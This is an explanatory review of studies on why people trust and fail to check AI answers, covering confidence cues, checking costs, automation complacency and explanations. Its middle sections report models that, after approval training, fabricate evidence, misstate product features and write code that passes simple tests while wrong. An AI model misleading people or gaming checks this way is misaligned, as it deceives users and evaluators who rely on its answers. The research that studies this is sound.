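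Stated certainty also had a strong effect, and both gaps narrowed when the researchers matched it to the model's confidence. For every model and both kinds of question, people were less confident in answers worded as "not sure" than "somewhat sure", and less confident in "somewhat sure" than "sure".

Every answer in these experiments was either right or wrong, and Steyvers and colleagues say it is an open question whether the results apply to longer answers to open-ended questions. Length could do additional harm in a partly true answer, because a longer answer may contain more claims to check and, if its length makes it seem more reliable, readers have less reason to check them.

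### How training on approval can widen the gap

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why a model's explanations sound so sure even if its probabilities are informative. One is that a model writes text that fits what it has already written, so once it has given an answer, the text that follows supports that answer. The other is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training. People compare or rate answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and developers then adjust the language model to score highly. If raters prefer long, confident explanations, the language model learns to write them.

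Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five people judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each and the passage available. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after the training.

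The training raised people's approval rate for the model's answers by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely changed the share of answers that were correct. The table shows how often people accepted the model's answers to questions it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
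| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' errors were harder to see, and the evaluators had not become lazier. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes started in favour of one option and ended in favour of the other, which exposed the mistake. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with fabricated economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

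The programming model learned to write wrong programs that passed the few simple tests people tend to try. After training, its code was also harder to read, so people relied more on those tests. In one example, the evaluator accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests, and rejected the untrained model's, which passed 58.3%. In such cases, the untrained model's program usually failed the first test.

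Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that this was ordinary training. They found from the published code that the model received only the first few hundred words of each passage during training. GPT-4o, given both the full and shortened passages, judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The language model could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not identify correct answers because it never received the passage. As a result, training could reward little except persuasive writing.

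Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two reading setups with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the full text. In the programming task, the original code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

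The original researchers replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation, since people often lack time to check a long text. But the paper does not mention that the reward model was not given the passage. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. The measurements of human judgement are therefore still evidence that people accept more errors from a model trained to persuade, but they are poor evidence of how much ordinary training has this effect.

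*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later found the same tendency in a different task. Small models acted as assistants in a simulated shop, where customers could see prices but had to ask about a product's features. The training rewarded customer satisfaction immediately after the conversation. When one model, Llama-3-8b, had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the figures were 11.8% and 67.9%.

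The researchers also estimated what the model treated as true from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers about the products. After the training, its claims were much less closely related to those probabilities. The researchers conclude that the training mainly weakened the link between the model's information and its statements, rather than making that information less accurate.

Liang and colleagues also measured the harm from "paltering", which means using true statements to mislead, as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. After training, the estimated damage that a paltering reply did to a customer's purchase nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.53 for an unsupported claim.

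In the disputed reading task, the reward model scored answers without seeing the passage, and in the shop, the training rewarded how satisfied customers were before they could check a product's features. The effects were also much smaller on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, where all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers counted rose by about 8% to 10%, compared with 27% to 58% in the shop. The studies suggest that approval training is most likely to make errors convincing when the person or model rating the answers can't check them. A rater who doesn't know when pharmacies began selling ibuprofen may well prefer an answer that gives the date as 1969 to one that describes it as uncertain.

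### Mixed evidence on tone

An explicit "I am not sure" lowers readers' confidence, but milder hedging may go unnoticed. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, to judge 15 pieces of chatbot advice on five health problems, including chest pain, heartburn and a child's fever. Ten pieces were accurate and five were inaccurate. Eight were worded confidently and seven tentatively.

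Accuracy had the strongest association with trust. People rated their trust in inaccurate advice about two points lower on a seven-point scale, while age, previous chatbot use and confidence in their own understanding of health information had no significant association with trust. The wording had little effect on how confident the chatbot seemed. The table shows Denecke and Gabarron's results on the same scale, averaged for each combination of accuracy and wording.

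| Advice | Wording | Number of scenarios | Chatbot sounded confident | Would follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Confident | 5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Accurate | Tentative | 5 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Inaccurate | Confident | 3 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Inaccurate | Tentative | 2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

People rated advice as less confident when they had reason to doubt it, however the chatbot phrased it. They may have been rating how convincing the advice was rather than its tone. The wording was also a weak test. One of the "tentative" answers said a headache with visual disturbance was "probably just eye strain or dehydration", which many readers would find reassuring. Denecke and Gabarron did not check beforehand that the two kinds of wording sounded different.

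People were more willing to follow the tentative wrong advice than the confident wrong advice, but the particular examples could easily explain this. One of the confident answers claimed that heartburn is never dangerous and told the user to ignore it. 77% of participants recognised that answer as inaccurate, while only 42% rejected each of the tentative wrong answers. Accuracy, tone and disclaimers did not vary independently, everyone saw the scenarios in the same order, and the researchers judged accuracy themselves without a clinician. Disclaimers had no consistent relationship with whether people would seek a second opinion.

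Accuracy had a strong effect in the health advice study, but readers could barely tell right exam answers from wrong ones. The likely explanation is that most adults know something about heartburn and fever, while few could answer exam questions from ten subjects. People who can judge the content need surface cues less. *Plausibility as Failure* offers some qualitative support for this, since its evaluators relied more on such cues as the tasks became denser. The errors in the health advice were also in its main recommendation, where they are easier to notice than one wrong detail in an otherwise sound answer.

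An adviser's personality may matter more than hedging. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a chatbot based on Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model. They instructed one to be extroverted and the other to be conscientious. Each of the 31 participants used both versions, playing an investor with set preferences who discussed four shares with the chatbot and then ranked them.

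The researchers measured how closely these rankings matched an expert's, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order. Participants averaged 0.26 with the conscientious adviser and 0.12 with the extroverted one. Yet they were more willing to use the extroverted adviser, rating their willingness at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for the conscientious one.

The evidence that they trusted the worse adviser more is weaker. In the full sample, only one of seven ratings, willingness to use the adviser, differed significantly. Emotional trust, meaning how content people felt about relying on the adviser, was significantly higher for the extroverted version only among participants whose preferences both versions had recorded reasonably well. The advisers' competence ratings were almost the same. Takayanagi and colleagues report no significance test for the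 difference in guidance. With 31 people and four shares per ranking, that difference could be due to chance.

The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to leave out serious drawbacks of the investments, so its answers could mislead by omission. The conscientious adviser gave a more balanced account. Participants may have liked the extroverted adviser's good news as much as its cheerful manner. In a separate comparison with 29 people, an adviser that took account of the investor's preferences led to better rankings than one that did not (0.31 compared with 0.11). Participants rated these two advisers about equally on everything except the financial knowledge the advisers provided.

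### Which cues have strong support

The evidence is strongest for length and explicit statements of certainty. Steyvers and colleagues varied both, using several models and two kinds of question, and found consistent effects. The evidence that hedges such as "probably" change readers' trust is weak. The studies of health advice and financial advisers can't separate the effect of an answer's tone from that of its content. People plausibly prefer a cheerful adviser, but testing this needs a larger experiment in which both advisers give the same information.

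None of these experiments isolated the effect of fluency, although it is often the first explanation people give for why AI errors are convincing. Wen and colleagues' trained model wrote more coherent arguments, but it also changed the evidence it offered. A direct test would give readers the same true and false claims in smooth and in clumsy prose. Even if both versions proved equally convincing, prose quality would no longer be a useful warning sign, because a model's false claims are seldom clumsy enough to stand out.

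## What checking costs, and why people check less as errors become rarer

Readers who can't tell right claims from wrong ones by the wording have to check them against other evidence. Checking one claim may take a couple of minutes, but an answer can contain dozens, and a full check takes as long when it finds nothing. The more often a model is right, the less often a check finds an error.

### How long a full check takes

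Suppose an answer contains n claims, each with the same probability p of being true. Suppose also that the claims are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all n claims are true is then p multiplied by itself n times, so:

chance of at least one false claim = 1 − pⁿ

If each of 30 claims has a 97% chance of being true, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. At two minutes a claim, a reader needs an hour to check them all. The table shows the chance of an error for other lengths and levels of accuracy. The accuracy figures are illustrative and do not describe any particular model.

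| Claims in the answer | Time for a full check | Each claim 97% likely to be true | Each claim 99% likely | Each claim 99.9% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 minutes | 22% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 30 | 1 hour | 60% | 26% | 3% |
| 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 95% | 63% | 10% |

Real errors tend to cluster, as they did in Min and colleagues' biographies of obscure people. At 97% accuracy, 30-claim answers still average 0.9 false claims each, but clustering concentrates those claims in fewer answers. In an extreme case, nine out of ten answers could be entirely right while the tenth contains nine false claims, so only 10% of answers would contain an error, instead of 60%.

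A user also has to compare the time spent prompting the AI, then checking and repairing its answer, with the time the work would take without AI. In interviews for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), regular chatbot users said they assumed an answer was wrong until they had checked it. One had stopped using chatbots to find research papers because sorting through invented ones took at least as long as finding real ones.

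### Why spot checks miss a single false claim

Most people who check an answer check only part of it. If an answer makes 30 claims, a reader might spend ten minutes checking five of them at random. The first check will expose an answer that the chatbot invented entirely, but if only one claim is false, the five checks have a 17% chance of including it.

A spot check misses every false claim only if all the claims the reader picks are true. If three of 30 claims are false and the reader checks five at random, the chance of that is 27/30 × 26/29 × 25/28 × 24/27 × 23/26, or 57%, so the spot check finds at least one error 43% of the time.

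| False claims out of 30 | Chance that five random checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 3 | 43% |
| 6 | 70% |
| 9 | 86% |
| 15 | 98% |
| 30 | 100% |

Spot checks therefore work well on answers that are mostly wrong but badly on answers that are mostly right. Clustered errors are easier to catch this way, since a spot check will usually find at least one false claim in an answer that has nine. But if only one of the 30 claims is false, the reader would have to check 27 of them to have a 90% chance of finding it, which takes 54 minutes.

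Passing a spot check is good evidence that a source is reliable. Suppose a reader checks five of the 30 claims in a chatbot's answer. The reader thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be good on the subject, with 97% of its claims true, or poor, with 60% true. A good chatbot would pass all five checks 86% of the time, and a poor one 8% of the time. After five passes, the reader should be 92% sure that the chatbot is good, but there is still a 57% chance that at least one of the other 25 claims is false. If the reader had known from the start that the chatbot was good, the five checks would have lowered the chance of an error in the answer only from 60% to 53%.

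These figures hold if readers choose which claims to check at random, which they probably don't. Claims that many web pages repeat, such as that ibuprofen lowers fever, are the quickest to check, and models seldom get them wrong. A reader who picks these easy claims has less than a 17% chance of finding the error, while one who checks obscure dates and numbers first may have a much higher chance.

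Users may also run checks that cannot reveal the fault. If a program fails only on unusual inputs, for example, running it once on a typical input will not expose the problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in a way that caused no obvious failure. Participants who missed these silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that produced no evidence of the defect, and others saw such evidence but misinterpreted it.

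### When a check is worth its cost

For someone who wants to save both time and trouble, a check is worth making when:

chance of error × loss from the error > cost of the check

If a reader values her time at £15 an hour, a two-minute check costs her 50p. If a claim has a 3% chance of being false, she should check it when an error would cost her more than 50p ÷ 0.03, or about £17. She can skip checking a date she mentions to a friend, since a mistake would do almost no harm, but she should look up a dose of ibuprofen because a wrong one could make her ill. If the chance of error falls to 0.3%, her threshold rises to about £167, and she should skip many checks that used to be worthwhile.

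*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. About a quarter described matching their checks to the likely consequences of a mistake. One respondent said they were more likely to check an answer if a mistake would matter more, if they knew less about the subject, or if the answer seemed illogical.

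The rule assumes that checking will reveal the error, but a user may lack the expertise to recognise it. If she recognises only half of all errors, each check is worth half as much, and the threshold at a 3% error rate doubles to £33. A person with no legal training can confirm that a court case exists but may not be able to tell whether it supports the argument. People who most need help with a subject therefore get the least from checking, unless they can pay an expert or find a source that states the answer plainly.

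Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, develop this into a mathematical model of a worker who can do a task by hand or give it to an AI and decide how carefully to check the result. A worker who detects an error redoes the task, which costs effort and may not succeed. In words, their formula for the value of checking is:

value of checking = (chance the AI is wrong) × (chance the worker detects it) × (gain from redoing the task) − (cost of checking)

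Putting more effort into checking raises the chance of detecting an error, but each extra unit of effort adds less. At certain points, a tiny difference in a worker's ability to detect errors abruptly changes the best strategy, for example from doing everything by hand to handing over the whole task. Workers who are good at checking gain from the AI, but those who are bad at it may sensibly hand over work and put little effort into checking it, which can lower the quality of their output. Huang and colleagues get this result without assuming that anyone is lazy or overrates the AI.

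Quality can fall because the worker doesn't bear the whole loss. In one illustrative example, success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, so the worker stops checking when more checking would still benefit the institution. The gap can be much wider. Suppose checking a report costs an employee 50p, and a mistake in it would cost the employee £10 in embarrassment and a client £1,000. At a 3% error rate, a check saves the client £30 on average but saves the employee only 30p, less than the check costs.

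An employer could pay for correct work, but that becomes expensive as the AI improves. Suppose a check costs a worker 50p of effort and always finds any error. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking raises the worker's chance of earning a bonus for a correct result by 20 percentage points, so a £2.50 bonus is enough to make it worthwhile. At a 1% error rate the bonus has to be £50, and at 0.1% it has to be £500. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. The proof extends work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, which the school's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises. An employer who can observe the checking could pay for that instead of for results.

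### Whether more truthful models can be more dangerous

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document published in March 2023, states that "hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful". It explains that users come to trust a model when it is right about subjects they know, and implies that they then trust it on subjects they don't. It also predicts that users will challenge and check answers less as mistakes become harder to spot, and may pay less attention to a model's hedges. OpenAI offered no data for the claim about danger.

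The claim could mean that each remaining error is more likely to do harm, or that users suffer more harm in total. To compare them, suppose that each answer contains a single claim, that a check always finds the error, and that users are as likely to check a right answer as a wrong one. Then:

undetected errors = error rate × (1 − share of answers checked)

| Error rate | Share of answers checked | Answers with an undetected error | Share of errors that go undetected |
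|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 4% | 20% |
| 5% | 10% | 4.5% | 90% |
| 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 50% |
| 3% | 0% | 3% | 100% |

In the second row, the model makes a quarter as many errors as in the first, but users check so much less that slightly more errors get past them. In the third row, checking falls by less and users are better off. At a 5% error rate, total missed errors exceed the original 4% only if users check fewer than 20% of answers. Below a 4% error rate, they can't return to that level even if nobody checks anything. The claim about each remaining error holds whenever people check less, which is a much weaker condition.

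A user can be better off despite more undetected errors, because checking has a cost too. If each check costs 50p and each undetected error costs £5, a hundred answers in the first row cost the user £40 in checks and £20 in errors. In the second row they cost £5 and £22.50, less than half as much in total. If each undetected error costs £100 instead, the totals are £440 and £455, so the user is worse off with the better model. But this user should have checked every answer, because at a 5% error rate each 50p check saves £5 on average.

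Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion with a more general model. In the model, a worker divides limited time between improving each project and completing more of them. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always improves their joint performance. If the worker overrates it, they reduce their own effort too quickly, and over some range a better AI makes the joint result worse. A worker who underrates the AI still benefits from improvements, but more slowly. The analysis is mathematical and does not show how often people overrate AI by enough to cause a loss.

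When other people bear the loss, a user can judge the model correctly and still cause more harm. In the example with a 5% error rate and 10% of answers checked, the user keeps the £35 saved on checks while someone else bears the loss from the additional errors. Harm can also increase because people use a better model more often or for more serious matters. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), AI triples the number of applications an agency reviews and better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

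There is some evidence for the assumption that people check right and wrong answers equally often. In an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people made decisions with help from a language model. When the answers carried no signs of uncertainty, participants did not check right and wrong ones at significantly different rates. The experiment may have missed a small difference, but the result fits Steyvers and colleagues' finding that readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the display showed how uncertain the model was about the whole answer or about individual relationships within it, participants searched the web more often to check wrong answers than right ones.

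In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) describe an "accuracy paradox", an argument close to OpenAI's. They warn regulators that pursuing accuracy alone may increase blind trust and weaken other safeguards. Their argument is legal and conceptual, so whether checking falls fast enough to cancel out an improvement in accuracy remains an empirical question.

### Rare targets in visual search

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports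 data from a game in which players look for illegal items in airport luggage. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

The effect also appears in experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 100 mammograms into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of these showed cancer, but the radiologists read so many other images that only about 1% of all their cases did. They missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 images in a single session, with cancer in half the cases, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

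Cancer was more common in the later session, and the radiologists also knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on the result. Evans and colleagues argue that this knowledge should have made them less careful. The researchers could not have run both parts of the study in the clinic, because radiologists would have noticed immediately if half their patients had cancer.

People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting one. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated *sensitivity*, how well people tell an image with a target from one without, from the *criterion*, how much evidence people require before they answer "present". When targets were rare, the criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "absent",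 a very large effect. Sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean journals published the most striking results.

Wandering attention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most of the misses when targets were rare to lapses in concentration.

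*Flow-by-Flow* applies the low-prevalence effect to AI, arguing that highly accurate output can be harder to check because inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. This is plausible for someone comparing a long AI summary with the original document and finding that sentence after sentence matches. The effect would add to the harm from people checking less, because the checks they still make would catch a smaller share of the errors.

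The comparison with chatbots is weaker in other ways. A tumour is visible in the image, but a wrong date doesn't look wrong in the text, so the reader needs another source to find it. The participants also knew their task was to find the target, while most chatbot users are trying to do something else.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, because this feedback repeatedly confirmed that targets were rare. Some experiments on sorting items into categories without such feedback have found the opposite shift, with people becoming more willing to put doubtful items in the rare category. Chatbot users rarely learn soon after reading a claim whether it was right, so laboratory figures such as Wolfe's probably overstate how much they shift towards missing rare errors.

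### Complacency with automation

Research on people who supervise machines is closer to the situation of a chatbot user. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on *automation complacency* and *automation bias*. In automation complacency, an operator monitors an automated system too little and misses its failures. In automation bias, a person gives too much weight to a decision aid, which can lead them to overlook a problem because the aid didn't flag it, or to follow a wrong recommendation.

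Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention. Parasuraman and Manzey report it in both experts and beginners, and conclude that simple practice does not remove it. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for a list of cases while drafting the rest of a brief is in a similar position, because checking the cases takes time away from drafting.

Paying less attention to a reliable machine can be sensible, although the word "complacency" suggests a fault. By the decision rule above, an operator should monitor a system less as its failures become rarer. The operator is at fault when they monitor less than the risk justifies, and an experiment can show this only if it establishes how much monitoring would have been worthwhile. Cachon offers the same explanation for workers who inspect AI output. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*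 reports that these workers put less effort into careful review because they calculate that it is unlikely to catch an error.

### Trust after a noticed error

For many people, one bad experience doesn't end complacency. Ryser and colleagues surveyed people online in the winter of 2024–25, using multiple-choice and open questions. Among the 187 respondents who used language models, 68% had noticed a hallucination. Asked how such errors had affected their trust, 49% said it had not changed, 20% reported a slight fall and 31% a large one. Many said they had become more careful with important questions but continued to use the model for others.

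Unchanged trust may be reasonable. Some respondents said they had been sceptical from the beginning, so they learned nothing new from a hallucination. The survey may have caused some of the loss of trust it recorded, because it included an example of a hallucination. One respondent said that after seeing it they felt unsure about every answer AI had ever given them. Ryser and colleagues questioned people only once, so their results cannot show whether trust recovers, or how quickly.

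Trust could recover because people don't notice most later errors. If a model is wrong 5% of the time and a user checks 10% of its answers, the user will find an error in only 0.5% of all answers. If they assume that every unchecked answer was right, they will estimate the error rate at 0.5%, a tenth of its true value. When a check costs 50p, they will then check only if an error would cost more than £100, although the correct threshold is £10. By checking less, they will find fewer errors, which will lower their estimate further.

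A more careful user would count only the answers they had checked. On average, one in twenty of those would be wrong, which is the true rate. But a user who checks ten answers has a 60% chance of finding no errors, so a reliable estimate takes many more checks.

### What people report and what they do

Surveys differ on how often people check. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 38% said they always checked, 51% checked selectively and 11% never did. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68% of chatbot users said they always checked factual content, 52% said they always checked numbers, and 8.5% said they rarely checked. Ryser and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked AI content. The samples and questions differed, so these figures can't show a trend.

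People probably overstate how much they check. Ryser and colleagues noticed that some respondents who said they checked everything also said they accepted AI summaries without question. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) recorded participants' behaviour and found that they hovered over or clicked on sources less than 25% of the time on every platform.

No published study appears to have measured directly whether the same people check a chatbot less as its errors become rarer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of experiments on AI errors, records whether each experiment measured scepticism, checking or reliance. Several measured only reliance, so they can show that people accepted a wrong answer but not whether they tried to check it. Ryser and colleagues call for studies that follow users over time and compare users'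 own accounts with their chat logs.

The evidence from visual search and automation makes it likely that people will check less as errors become rarer, and the decision rule predicts this even for a perfectly rational user, but neither shows how much less. Nobody yet knows how far checking would fall if a chatbot's error rate dropped from 20% to 5%. If it fell from 80% of answers to 50%, users would be left with fewer undetected errors than before, but if it fell to 10%, they would be left with more.

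## How far explanations and citations help users to check

Few people will search for evidence on every claim in an answer, so many chatbots include some with the answer. An explanation gives reasons for the answer, and a citation links a claim to a source. Both could make checking easier. If the ibuprofen answer linked its date to an official record of when pharmacies could first sell the drug without a prescription, a reader could find the error in under a minute. But a reader may also take the link as a sign that the date is right and never open it.

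Explanations usually come from the same model as the answer. A model that gives the wrong date can also write a plausible reason for it, for example that doctors had by then prescribed ibuprofen for years without serious problems.

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia, aiming to fool other people, and some claims mixed true and false details. One correctly described Joe Torre as a manager of the New York Yankees who won four World Series championships, but ranked him third instead of fifth in baseball history for wins.

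The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. The other four also saw, respectively, ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation by ChatGPT that included a verdict, ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim, and both the passages and the explanation. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict in 78% of its explanations. The table shows how often people judged claims correctly when that verdict was right and when it was wrong.

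| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so participants did worse than chance when the explanation was wrong. They spent about as long on these claims as on claims with correct explanations, which suggests that the wrong explanations did not make them suspicious.

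This doesn't show in the overall averages. People with explanations were right 74% of the time and people with passages 73%, and each claim took 1.0 minute with explanations, compared with 2.5 with passages. If a better model had got 95% of the verdicts right and people had behaved in the same way, those with explanations would have scored about 84% and those with passages about 78%. But people with explanations would still have accepted most of the wrong explanations.

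Showing people arguments on both sides made them less likely to follow a wrong verdict, but also less likely to follow a right one. In the Torre example, ChatGPT repeated that he ranked third when arguing for the claim and stated that he ranked fifth when arguing against it, so readers had to guess which was true. People given both passages and an explanation did not do significantly better than people given passages alone. When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself.

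Contradictions also helped in a larger experiment. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people in the United States eight difficult questions each, with answers from an imaginary chatbot called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. People then gave their own answer and said whether they would ask Theta a follow-up question.

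| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Would ask a follow-up when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 65% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | 28% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% | 47% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 26% |

People often agreed with wrong answers that came without explanations or sources, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it for wrong ones, as a useful aid should. But both made people less interested in asking anything further, explanations more so than sources (last column).

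Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. For example, Theta said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions therefore helped people reject wrong answers, but people still accepted most of them. Since the contradictions arose by chance in three questions, some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

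### A weaker result on "false trust"

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high school graduates AI answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. These participants could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

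Palod and colleagues studied five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text that some models write before they answer, and a third saw a summary of it. The fourth saw an argument for the answer, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it. A different model wrote these arguments afterwards. The study defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

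| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 44% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, which contradicts their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased it. The one-sided argument did raise acceptance of wrong answers, from 54% to 58%, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference is about four answers. The lower figure for arguments on both sides agrees with Si and colleagues' finding, but it also depends on a few answers.

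In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the reasoning trace. But the one-sided argument came from a second model that only had to justify the first model's answer. A reader who finds an explanation satisfying may therefore have learned very little about how the AI reached its answer.

### The full document, three passages or an AI explanation

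Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), of the Australian research agency CSIRO, gave participants a task closer to office work. An AI model had extracted five details from each of three news articles about threatened animals into a table: where the study took place, what digital technology it used, what threatened the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. The researchers replaced some of these answers with plausible false ones, so that about 30% of what participants saw was wrong. For an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, the correct main finding was that feeding predators elsewhere cut nest predation from 53% to 22%. In the false version, the feeding raised breeding success by 35%.

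The 162 participants, all in the United States, marked each answer as correct or incorrect. A third could open the full article, another third saw the three paragraphs that a standard search method ranked as closest to the answer, and the rest saw an explanation by an AI model. Irons and colleagues report the first four rows of the table below. The last two rows are estimates calculated from the first four, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers each group marked were wrong.

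| Measure | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but it is a poor measure of error detection, because someone who accepted every answer would have scored 70%. Out of 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, people with AI explanations would have accepted about 18 of the wrong ones, compared with eight for people with the full article and six for people with passages. People with passages took over a quarter less time than people with the full article and did not accept more wrong answers, but they rejected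 more correct ones.

The groups were about equally confident in their judgements, and they trusted the supporting material equally, whether it was the article, the passages or the explanation. But the explanations raised people's trust in the AI that had written the answers.

The researchers told participants in this experiment that "a different AI will check the answer", but had instructed that AI to justify the answer. Some of its explanations contradicted wrong answers anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. The result therefore applies to an AI that justifies an answer, as chatbots usually do when they explain their own. An AI instructed to look for mistakes might have helped people catch more of them.

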